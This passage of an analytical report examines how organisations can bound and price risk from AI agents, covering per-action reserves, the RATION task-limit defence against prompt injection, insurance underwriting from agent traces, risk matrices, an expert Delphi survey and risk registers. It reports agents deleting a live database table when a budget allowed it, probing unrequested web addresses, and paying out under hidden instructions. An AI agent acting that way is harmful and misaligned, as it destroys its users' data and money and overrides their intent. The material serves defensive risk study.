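|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft order | 2% | €200 | 0% | €0 |
| Place an order that is easy to cancel | 2% | €200 | 10% | €0.40 |
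| Pay a known supplier | 0.5% | €2,000 | 50% | €5 |
| Pay a new supplier | 2% | €2,000 | 90% | €36 |

A budget accounts for the risk already taken. If each task has a risk budget of €50 and paying a new supplier uses €36 of it, the agent can pay one new supplier but not two, because only €14 is left after the first. The second payment goes to the colleague for approval.

In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. The paper suggests that few organisations adopted the idea because ordinary permissions work reasonably well for people, who, unlike agents, act slowly and have to live with the consequences.

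### A reserve that runs down

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, treats each action as a small insurance policy. The agent never holds the passwords to a database or payment service. It can only propose actions, and a fixed program handles each proposal in three steps:

1. **Quote.** The program works out what the action would do, puts it in one of seven classes and calculates a reserve, the amount to set aside for a possible loss.
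2. **Bind.** If the reserve fits the remaining budget, the program deducts it and issues a token for that action. Otherwise it substitutes a safer action, such as a log entry instead of a deletion, or a draft for human approval instead of a large payment.
3. **Commit.** The tool accepts the token only if nothing relevant has changed since the quote.

An action's class depends partly on whether it can be reversed. Overwriting a value that someone can restore is in a milder class than deleting a whole table. Reading data, adding records and making payments below a fixed cap are all priced at zero.

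The reserve $\bar c_t$ for action $t$ is the estimated extra loss compared with the safer action, plus a margin for error. The budget left before that action is

$$B_t = B_0 - \sum_{s<t} \bar c_s$$

The program doesn't refund a reserve when an action turns out well, but in return it offers a guarantee. If the chance that a loss exceeds its reserve is at most $\alpha_s$ for each action, the chance that total losses ever exceed total reserves is at most the sum of the $\alpha_s$. To keep that sum to 5% over 100 actions, each reserve must have a 99.95% chance of covering its action's loss. By the rule of three, an office would need about 6,000 comparable actions with no loss above the reserve to support that figure. Chen leaves the direct test of this per-action assumption to later work.

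Chen tried the method on a database, a simulated refund desk, and recorded agent runs from a shop and an airline. The refund results show the trade-off best, because the losses there include those from wrongly refusing a customer. "Authority released" is the share of the agent's proposed actions that went ahead, weighted by how consequential they were.

| Control on the refund agent | Authority released | Average loss |
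|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

A budget of 700 gave the agent about as much authority as the fixed cap, with half the loss. However, the simulation has only five scenarios, and Chen chose the losses. Chen also measured how much authority the agents were given, but not how many tasks they completed.

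The database results are less encouraging. Chen replayed 360 runs and found no loss with budgets up to 5,500, because no action with a price could go ahead. Raising the budget from 6,250 to 6,500 increased the average loss from $227 to $947, because the larger budget allowed deletions. The average loss with no control was about $1,075. At the largest budget tested, 8,000, the program withheld 45% of the agent's authority but prevented only about 12% of the loss.

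In a live test, three models worked on a real database, and one task gave them a reason to delete a table that was still in use. With a budget of 500, the program prevented every loss in 30 runs, because deleting the table required a reserve of about 6,359. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in all five runs, and the third deleted it in two. A budget can cap the damage, but it doesn't prevent a harmful action that it is large enough to cover.

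Pricing each action separately can also miss the risk of many small ones. In one of Chen's stress tests, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 and exceeded the budget, but ten $50 coupons needed no reserve. Chen fixed this by adding up everything a shop pays the same customer within a set period and reserving 1.5 times the amount by which the total exceeds $50. The ten coupons then also need a reserve of 675, and the program checks the whole bundle before issuing the first one.

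### Limits for a whole task

RATION, which Du and colleagues developed mainly at the AI company Perplexity, counts behaviour instead of money. Its main purpose is to stop attacks that hide instructions in web pages and files.

Before a task starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts explicit limits, such as "email only this address" or "spend at most $200 per transfer". It also assigns the request to a category of similar past tasks. Each category has a list of permitted tools and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text processed. Each threshold is normally the 95th percentile of past harmless runs.

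During the task, a fixed program checks every tool call. It blocks calls that break an explicit limit or use a tool not on the list. If a call would exceed a threshold, the program pauses it and prompts the agent to reconsider. It doesn't block these calls outright because about one in twenty harmless runs would also exceed a given threshold. The threshold rises by half after each pause, so it works more like a series of warnings than a fixed budget. An agent that started with a threshold of 10 calls could make over 100 after six pauses.

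Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of tasks that include attacks:

| Test set | Successful attacks, without → with RATION | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

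RATION reduced the completion of ordinary tasks by at most five percentage points, on AgentDyn, which is well within the margin of error of about 12 points. A stricter defence that removes tools in advance cut the success rate of attacks on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 29.0% of tasks when nobody was attacking it. RATION's trade-off is much better, although one attack in six still succeeded on DTap. RATION also increased the text the models processed by a third in the telecoms part of DTap.

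Most of the protection comes from the explicit limits, and counting across actions helped most when the user had said what to count. On AgentDyn, limits on single actions reduced successful attacks from 53.7% to 22.4%, and adding limits on totals, such as "at most three emails", reduced them to 9.1%. Adding the tool list reduced them to 5.9%, and adding thresholds based on past behaviour reduced them to 1.4%. The thresholds also lowered task completion by more than six percentage points, with or without an attack. On the telecoms tasks, they stopped no additional attacks.

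Attackers who knew how RATION worked raised the success rate of attacks on the telecoms tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%, mainly by altering the descriptions of tools, which RATION treats as reliable. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut the success rate to 1.2%. RATION also helped when there was no attacker. In one test where a requested web page was missing, agents without protection responded unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for example by probing addresses nobody had asked for, while agents with RATION never did.

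RATION's thresholds are easy to set from logs, but they don't account for the size of a loss. A payment of €5 and one of €5,000 each count as one call, unless the user has set a limit on the amount. Chen's reserves reflect the amount, but calculating them requires loss estimates that few organisations have.

### From an agent's logs to an insured loss

An insurer needs such estimates to set a premium. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) derives them from traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. The paper calls this method trace-economic underwriting (underwriting is how an insurer decides what to cover and at what price).

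Fixed rules score every action for how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly the agent caused the result. The rules multiply the weighted sum by a score for irreversibility, so an action that changes nothing scores zero. The trace's overall score combines the average action with the worst ones. Together with the customer's assets and the type of task, it determines the chance of a claim $p$ and the size of the loss $S$. The expected claim is

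$$L = p\,v\,(1-\rho)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\max(S-D,\,0),\,C)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the deductible, $C$ the most the insurer will pay, $\rho$ the share that the customer keeps, and $v$ a discount for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss. In an invented example, an action has a 2% chance of losing €50,000, and the policy has a deductible of €5,000, a limit of €30,000, a customer share of 10% and a $v$ of 0.8. The expected claim is €432, while the expected loss is €1,000. The formula measures what the insurer would owe, which can be much less than the harm.

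On a simulated portfolio, prices based on traces differed from the expected claim by $569 on average, compared with $17,700 for a flat price per product. Much of this improvement is built in, because similar rules generate both the prices and the claims. A fairer test used 5,000 real traces of coding agents. When a failed run was paired with a successful one, the failed run had the higher risk score about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

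Xu and colleagues also used the scores to decide which runs a person should review. On 1,000 real coding traces, reviewing 18.8% of runs cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction while examining 51.3% of runs. But the losses are calculated using an assumption about how much a review helps. The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so real reviews might prevent far less loss.

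### Estimating a risk nobody can observe

Two other proposals estimate a hidden state instead of pricing visible actions. One of these, *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026), multiplies three quantities: how uncertain an agent is about its situation, how abruptly its view has just changed, and the average loss in the worst cases. Dixon tested the measure on share prices from 2021 to 2025, using a language model to estimate whether markets were calm or in crisis. The measure peaked during the turmoil of March to June 2025. The test shows that the calculation works on market data, but it is little evidence of how well it would work for agents that delete files or pay the wrong supplier. The formula also has a serious gap because it gives an agent with no doubts a risk of zero, even though Dixon notes that a confident but mistaken agent can be very risky.

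*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) deals more directly with gradual change. It monitors an agent's behaviour for surprises, attributes them to slowly changing risks in the agent's data, hardware or model, and compares each risk with its own budget. In the paper's example, a medical assistant gives an unusually confident answer, and CENTRY attributes this to the data and switches off a doubtful source. All the figures are invented, and the paper supports the method with theorems instead of experiments. One theorem limits how long CENTRY takes to detect a lasting change, but it assumes that CENTRY learns the new trend as soon as it begins, and recognising the trend is the hard part of detecting a real gradual harm.

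### Would insurers know the risk?

Insurers could supply better estimates because they lose money when theirs are wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with firms that certify AI systems without paying for failures. Trout works for an AI insurer and so has an interest in the argument, but there is a good precedent for it. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists responded to the premium rises of the 1970s with a project that pooled confidential claims to find out what was going wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15–25% less for cover. The death rate among anaesthetised patients fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to about one in 100,000 by the 1990s, though the project was probably only one of several causes.

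Insurers have hardly any claims involving agents to pool. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that don't mention AI, so nobody had priced it separately. Xu and colleagues had no settled claims to use and estimated the size of losses from 31 public cases. Insurers may also be too optimistic. Nearly half of the underwriters in one survey of the Lloyd's market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while in another survey only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues argue, however, that nuclear insurers set fairly accurate prices with very little data, and that tests of an agent can partly replace past claims. Such tests would have the same weaknesses that make incident rates from evaluations hard to interpret.

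The data would also go out of date quickly. By Trout and colleagues' figures, the length of the tasks an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. They recommend repeated testing and premiums that depend on how much a customer uses AI.

Correlated claims are a harder problem. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one bad update could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, better information about each agent did not keep the insurer solvent. Adding a large charge for extreme losses allowed premiums to cover claims 79.8% of the time, up from 4.5%, but fewer customers bought the insurance. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now. That may be prudent, but the premium then leaves out one of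 the most important systemic risks. Trout and colleagues also expect private insurers to provide almost no cover for catastrophes above about $50 billion, and governments to carry most of that risk.

A premium also reflects harm to outsiders only where the insured firm is legally liable and its policy covers that liability. If the purchasing agent damages a supplier's system, the supplier can sue and the office's insurer may have to pay. If thousands of agents gradually stop buying from small suppliers, those suppliers lose business but probably have no legal claim. Clearer liability rules would bring more harm into the premium, but only harm that a court would attribute to a particular firm.

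### Harm spread across many budgets

Suppose each order by a purchasing agent does €0.10 of harm to other people, for instance by weakening local competition. A firm that places 1,000 orders a year causes €100 of harm, and 10,000 such firms cause €1 million. A budget for each task would miss this total, because €0.10 is negligible and the count restarts with each task. A yearly budget for each firm would show at most €100, and only if the firm counted harm to others.

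Budgets based on past behaviour can also drift, just as baselines drift when developers compare each release only with the last. If an office's agents slowly take over more work and the office recalculates RATION's thresholds from its latest logs, the thresholds will rise with the workload.

Chen's fix for the coupons adds them up separately for each customer. Ten coupons for one customer would therefore require a reserve, but one coupon for each of 10,000 customers would not, although the shop would be giving away $500,000. To catch this, the shop would have to keep a total across all its customers. A wider budget, meant to catch harm from many firms, would need a total across all of those firms. An insurer with many clients, a model provider or a regulator could keep it.

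Whoever kept that total would still need a price for the harm. Nobody has a reliable price for lost skills or weaker competition, and it would probably change as the harm accumulated. If small suppliers can survive losing 10% of their sales but not 30%, an order that bypasses them does little damage early on and much more later. The price of that damage would then depend on what thousands of other firms had already bought, which neither the agent nor its owner can see.

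## How should the risks be ranked?

An organisation that can't put a price on every risk still has to decide which to deal with first. Many use a **risk matrix**, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. They score each risk from 1 to 5 on both scales, multiply the two scores, and deal first with the risks that have the highest products. According to Pickering's *Risk matrices*, organisations use the results to rank risks, justify proposals and show that a control has worked.

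### How multiplying scores can mislead

Suppose a firm uses these scales, which are invented:

| Score | Likelihood per year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | 1–5% | $10,000–$1 million |
| 3 | 5–10% | $1–10 million |
| 4 | 10–50% | $10–100 million |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over $100 million |

It then scores three risks:

| Illustration | Yearly chance | Loss | Score | Expected annual loss |
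|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate orders | 60% | $20,000 | 5 × 2 = 10 | $12,000 |
| Payment to a fraudster | 20% | $100,000 | 4 × 2 = 8 | $20,000 |
| Failure of a shared payment system | 0.1% | $1 billion | 1 × 5 = 5 | $1,000,000 |

The payment to a fraudster scores higher than the system failure, although the system failure has fifty times the expected loss. The loss from the system failure is 10,000 times larger, but its loss score is only 5, compared with 2 for the payment. The system failure is 200 times less likely, and its likelihood score is 1, compared with 4. The scores rank losses by size, but multiplying them makes sense only if they also measure how much larger one loss is than another.

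The scores put all three risks in the reverse of the correct order. Tossing a coin for each pair would get half the pairs right on average. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) describes this case as "worse than useless". It can arise when frequent risks tend to be small and rare ones large, a pattern that is probably common with agents.

Cox found three other problems. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. On the scales above, an 11% chance of losing $11,000 and a 49% chance of losing $990,000 both score 8, although the second has 400 times the expected loss. Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings. For example, a wrong payment might cost €50 or €50,000, and the matrix doesn't specify which figure to score. Finally, the categories can't be used to divide up a budget,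 because they show roughly how big a risk is but not what it would cost to reduce.

Cox also proved a theorem about when a matrix can agree with a ranking by numbers. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains it for project managers. A matrix can cause problems even if a firm requires only that every risk rated "high" has a larger expected loss than every risk rated "low". The lowest likelihood band starts at zero and includes risks so improbable that their expected loss is almost nothing, so the firm can't rate anything in that band "high", even a billion-dollar loss. Finer bands, like the tenfold steps that Wisakanto and colleagues use, help because they separate 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100 million.

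### Why people keep using them

Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations but finds them very effective in workshops. They keep participants on track, make priorities somewhat more consistent and start discussions that can be more useful than the rating itself. In a reply to critics, Talbot argues that studying a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs reveals little about how it performs in practice. Cox concludes only that matrices should be used with caution and that the judgements built into them should be explained. Cox also notes that little research has tested whether matrices improve decisions, which weakens Talbot's case as well.

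*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the scores with ranges of values and probability distributions. This would preserve most of what Talbot values, because a workshop can discuss ranges as easily as scores. The firm could write "0.05–0.2% a year, $0.5–2 billion" for the payment system and draw those ranges as a box on the grid. People would still have a picture to argue over, with a larger box showing more uncertainty, and would lose only the product of the two scores.

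### What 272 experts said

Good data are even scarcer for risks to society as a whole, so researchers usually rely on expert opinion instead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, as SaferAI did in its work on cyberattacks, with three rounds of anonymous ratings and comments from September to November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts.

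The experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional AI-specific measures, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

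| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
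| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
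|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average chance of catastrophe above 10%. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five were above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

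The order of the top five risks means little, since their severity scores are within 0.05 points of each other. The ranking also depends on the measure. False information is fifth by average severity but at best seventh by chance of catastrophe, behind misalignment and governance failure.

Average severity also has the matrix's flaw. A risk that is certain to cause "severe" harm scores 4, while one with equal chances of "minor" and "catastrophic" harm scores 3.5. Yet the first costs at most $10 billion, and the second costs at least $50 billion on average.

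Multi-agent risks were a separate category, in which 109 experts claimed expertise. They were not among the top five by severity, and their estimated chance of causing a catastrophe with mitigations was between 5% and 10%. One expert considered them more a catalyst for other risks than a risk in themselves. If so, rating them separately probably understates their importance. For example, if trading agents that copied each other caused a crash, experts might already have counted the damage under inequality and unemployment.

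### What the percentages mean

A figure like 21.5% is the average of the experts' estimates. Saeri and colleagues say that such figures are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. An average can also hide disagreement. If nine experts say 2% and one says 92%, the average is 11%, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts differed sharply on how likely catastrophe is. The 95% intervals show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so the whole panel could be further from the truth than the intervals suggest.

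The percentages also can't be added up. The categories overlap, so an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Nobody asked the experts to estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if a single event would trigger them all. The study doesn't show where in this range the chance falls.

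"Catastrophe" also covers very different events. At Wisakanto and colleagues' rate of $10 million per death, a million deaths would be a hundred times worse than a $100 billion loss. Some experts may have reached the financial threshold by adding up ordinary losses. One expert put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, perhaps by spreading $100 billion over five years, and argued that AI-assisted cyberattacks and scams were already catastrophic by that standard.

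The survey's figures are also a poor measure of marginal risk, meaning the harm that AI would add. Respondents were asked how likely harm was to occur "from" each AI risk, but not how likely the same harm would be without AI. In a comment on Slattery's (2026) forum post *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of risk. If they would not, AI might simply be present in harms that would happen anyway.

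Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite a range of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, and the panel's highest figure is about 60 times the top of that range. But one of those tournaments defined catastrophe as 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study would count a $100 billion loss, so much of the gap comes from different definitions.

Some of the gap may also be real disagreement. Earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with strong records do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and here they rated risks in their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard under which 2% and 20% would count as consistent.

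MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. For a catastrophe that kills a million people, the argument holds even if the 10% estimate is greatly exaggerated, because a 1% chance would still be far too high. The argument is weaker for a $100 billion loss, which is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output.

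### Do severity scales undercount gradual harm?

All 272 experts also picked the three risks that concerned them most over the same five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity.

The severity scale may explain part of this difference. Its ten kinds of harm don't include lost skill or dependence on AI, so an expert who feared these had to rate them in terms of money, deaths or rights. One expert chose overreliance as a top concern because it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing" and is extremely difficult to reverse, but the scale doesn't directly measure these qualities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find its thresholds easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social and economic change.

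However, several other gradual risks scored highly on the same scale. Environmental harm, inequality and power centralisation all stayed above 10% with mitigations. Environmental harm has its own column in the scale, inequality is fairly easy to express in money, and power centralisation fits under democratic norms. The scale therefore seems to undercount harms it has no column for, whether they are gradual or sudden.

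The gap has other possible explanations. Everyone could choose overreliance as a concern, but only those who claimed expertise in it rated its severity, and they may judge it more accurately. People may also have picked overreliance because they see it every day, or because they think it is almost certain to do moderate harm. The five-year limit applied to both questions, so it can't explain the gap, but it could have lowered overreliance in both rankings if most of the harm comes later.

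A direct test would be to add a column for lost human capability, with levels such as "most staff can't do the task without AI", and ask a similar panel again. If overreliance rose well above 20th place, the old scale was probably part of the reason it ranked so low.

### Comparing the criteria

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* lets users sort the 24 risks by chance of catastrophe, average severity or the change that mitigation brings. The best ranking depends on the decision. The table below uses invented figures to compare five criteria for the purchasing agent. The first three risks come from the illustration in the first section. In the fourth, the buyers' knowledge runs out after 28 months, and the office then overpays by €10,000 a year.

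| Illustration | Wrong quantity | Fraudulent supplier | Leaked credentials | Lost purchasing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in first year | €2,000 | €2,000 | €2,000 | €0 |
| Expected loss over five years | €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 | €26,700 |
| Worst case | €200 per order | €20,000 | €2 million | €10,000 a year |
| Time to put right | A week | Six months | Never, if the firm closes | Three years |
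| Time from first sign to full harm | Two days | An hour | Minutes | 28 months |
| Loss avoided per €1 spent on a control | €8 | €12 | €2 | €4 |

**Expected loss** suits harms that a firm can absorb and expects to happen again. It requires choosing a period, and for gradual harms that choice can decide the ranking. Lost knowledge, for example, ranks last over one year and first over five.

Ranking by **worst case** protects against ruin, so it rightly puts the leaked credentials first. But it needs a minimum likelihood, because people can imagine a disaster for almost any risk. In the Delphi study, every risk had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, so asking whether a risk could be catastrophic would not have ruled out any of them.

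**Irreversibility** is a reason to act early, because later corrections won't work. One Delphi expert used roughly this criterion to choose top concerns. The expert set aside likely harms that institutions could probably fix, such as privacy breaches, and chose overreliance, dangerous capabilities and conflicts among AI systems. Of these, only dangerous capabilities is in the top five by severity.

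**Speed** is more useful for choosing the type of control than for setting priority. A leak that does its damage in minutes needs a limit already in place, while a slow loss of skill leaves time to measure and respond. Slow harms can still be urgent if the chance to prevent them passes early. Another expert chose loss of human agency partly because the best opportunities to avoid the worst outcomes might all come in the next five years.

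**Benefit per unit of mitigation** is the most useful criterion for spending a budget, and the hardest to apply to society-wide risks. In the Delphi study, experts estimated that mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics, but only from 18% to 11% for power centralisation. This might mean that competition between developers is easier to fix, or that experts imagined different policies, since the survey didn't specify the measures or their cost. It also didn't ask which measures would work. A risk that is expensive to reduce may still need attention, for instance through restrictions on where people use the system.

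Every criterion also depends on whose losses count. The Delphi panel judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators most of the responsibility for addressing those risks. A developer that ranks risks by its own expected loss will therefore underweight harms to the public.

It seems best for a single organisation to use the criteria in sequence. It should first deal with any reasonably plausible harm that it could not survive or undo, even if the control looks expensive relative to the expected loss. It can then rank the remaining risks by loss avoided per euro spent, over a period long enough for gradual harms to appear. The office would first cap spending on the agent's card, then confirm new suppliers' bank details by phone, then add a check on quantities. Practice for the buyers ranks last, but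 it still saves four times its cost. The office should start it in the first year, while someone there still knows what paper should cost and can teach the others.

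## How could one register record both sudden and gradual risks?

The office's ranking will go out of date as its buyers forget more and its agent takes on more work. The office will notice this only if someone writes down each risk and reviews the entry regularly. A risk register is the usual place for this, but its columns suit events much better than trends.

### Fields that fit an event but not a trend

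NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) recommends describing each risk as a cause and its effect. "I'm worried about floods" is too vague to analyse, but a storm surge that floods the data centre and stops business is specific enough. Both sudden and gradual risks can be described this way, but the columns after the description are harder to use for both.

| Usual field | Payment to a fraudster | Staff gradually miss more of an agent's errors |
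|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Chance of a payment this year | Some decline may be almost certain, but its speed is unknown |
| Impact | Amount paid | Small now, larger each month |
| Exposure (likelihood × impact) | Average yearly loss | Depends on the month chosen |
| Status | Open or closed | "Open" for years, whatever the level |
| Owner, response and cost | Fits | Fits |

The concepts behind a risk register's columns are broad enough to cover both sudden and gradual risks. ISO 31000 (2018), the international guideline on risk management, defines an event as an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances", which includes a slow decline. Under the same guideline, a consequence can be certain and can grow through cumulative effects.

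NIST lets organisations set a minimum exposure and leave risks below it out of the register. This common rule could exclude gradual risks altogether. The risk of the office losing its purchasing knowledge would fall below the minimum in the first year, when the loss costs nothing and the knowledge is easiest to protect.

### Seven additions

For a gradual risk, the register needs fields for the risk's level and how that level is changing. The table uses the example of an invented manufacturer whose AI agent places 100,000 purchase orders a year. Staff check the orders, and every quarter a tester plants 100 errors among them to see how many the staff catch.

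| Added field | What it records | Illustration: staff checks |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity tracked | Something measurable that stands for the harm | Share of planted errors caught |
| Current level | The latest measurement | 80% |
| Rate of change | Movement per month | Down 2 points |
| Threshold | The level the company won't accept | 60% |
| Time to threshold | Distance to the threshold divided by the rate | 10 months |
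| Reversibility | How long recovery takes, and whether it is possible | About a year of practice (a guess) |
| Review trigger | The level or event that prompts a decision | 78%, or a new model |

This design is an untested synthesis, not an adopted standard, but several parts have precedents. NIST recommends key risk indicators that give early warning, such as a rise in outsiders scanning a network for weaknesses, whereas a break-in may appear in audit logs only after it has happened. NIST's *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM and Governance Oversight* (2025) mentions "risk velocity", and its sample summary for senior leaders has columns for the last, current and residual assessments. The design puts such information in the register itself, where the owner has to fill it in.

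The threshold should be based on how much harm the organisation decides is acceptable. In NIST's example, the general aim that email should work for most of the day becomes a limit of five minutes' interruption during core hours. The manufacturer might decide to tolerate an expected loss of $200,000 a year from mistaken orders, then work out what detection rate that requires.

The review trigger has to leave time to act. Suppose new training takes six months to stop the decline, and up to three months can pass between tests. Detection could fall for nine months after it passes the trigger, so the trigger should be

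$$60\% + 2 \times (6 + 3) = 78\%$$

The latest score is only two points higher. A company that waited until the score reached 60% would start the training after the damage it wanted to avoid had begun.

The calculation assumes a steady decline. If staff who know less also check less, as in the earlier model with feedback, they will reach the threshold sooner.

### Four entries for one company

The manufacturer's register contains three risks of sudden loss and one gradual decline. All the figures are invented.

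| Illustration | Payment fraud through hidden instructions | Mistaken orders | Fault shared with other firms | Declining ability to catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of payments | Head of purchasing | Head of operations | Training manager |
| Evidence | Agent paid on 6 of 300 test pages; number of attackers is a guess | Audit found 10 harmful orders in 100,000 | No case yet; engineers' estimate | Staff caught 86 of 100 planted errors last quarter and 80 this quarter |
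| Expected annual loss | $8,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 | Included in the other entries |
| Uncertainty range | $800–$80,000 | $30,000–$250,000 | $10,000–$200,000 | 72–88% of errors caught |
| Main control | Staff approve every new bank account | Staff check orders | Staff place urgent orders by hand | Regular practice without the agent |
| Reversibility | Money rarely comes back | Many orders can be cancelled within a week | Recovery takes days | About a year of practice |
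| Review trigger | Bank refuses twice as many payments as usual | More than 15 harmful orders in a year | Provider announces a major update | Detection below 78% |

In the entry for payment fraud, the company guesses that 20 attackers a year will place hidden instructions where its agent reads them. With a 2% success rate and a $20,000 limit on each payment, the expected annual loss is $8,000. The range is wide because the number of attempts could be 2 or 200. Khoo and colleagues suggest further controls, such as filtering web content before it reaches the model. They warn that detectors trained on past attacks may miss new ones, so the entry should give the date of the latest tests.

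**Mistaken orders.** One order in 10,000 is harmful, staff miss 20% of the harmful ones, and each missed order costs $50,000:

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 20\% \times \$50{,}000 = \$100{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

Ten harmful orders in one audit are consistent with a long-run average of about 5 to 18 a year. The range in the table reflects only this uncertainty and the uncertainty about detection, because the cost of each missed order is fixed at $50,000.

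The shared fault is a bad update that stops the agent on the same day that many of the company's competitors and suppliers lose theirs. The engineers estimate the chance at 2% a year and the loss at $2 million. They could easily be wrong about the chance, so its range is 0.5% to 10%.

The entry for the decline in staff ability has no loss of its own. The harm appears when staff miss a bad order, approve a fraudster's account or struggle to place orders by hand. The entry still needs a separate owner, because the head of purchasing may be satisfied as long as bad orders stay rare. The company expects only two missed orders a year, so it might take a long time for actual losses to reveal the decline.

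*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with stolen data. Criminals sometimes improve the systems they have broken into so that they can keep using them. The victim's systems may then seem to run better than ever until the loss is discovered. Similarly, when an agent works well most of the time, it can be hard to notice that its checkers are getting worse at their job.

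### Why the losses can't simply be added

The expected losses in the first three entries total $148,000 a year. That total is correct only while staff catch 80% of errors. If the detection rate falls by 2 percentage points a month, it reaches 60% after 10 months. Staff then miss 40% of harmful orders instead of 20%, and the expected loss from mistaken orders doubles to $200,000 a year, even though the agent makes no more mistakes.

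The company could raise the estimate for mistaken orders to $200,000, or leave that entry alone and record a $100,000 loss for the decline. Either looks reasonable, but doing both counts the same $100,000 twice. If each entry's owner assumes the other has recorded the $100,000, the register omits it.

A better approach is to record the link itself. Quinn and colleagues include a "dependencies" field in their risk detail record, a longer document that supplements each row of the register. This field could show that each percentage point drop in the detection rate adds $5,000 a year to the loss from mistaken orders. Whenever the training manager enters a new test result, the head of purchasing can update the loss in a minute.

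The link also affects the forecast. NIST recommends using the same period for every likelihood, and the manufacturer uses a year. If detection keeps falling throughout that year, it will average 68% rather than today's 80%, and the expected loss will be $160,000. The $100,000 figure is based on today's rate of loss, so it is too low for next year's budget.

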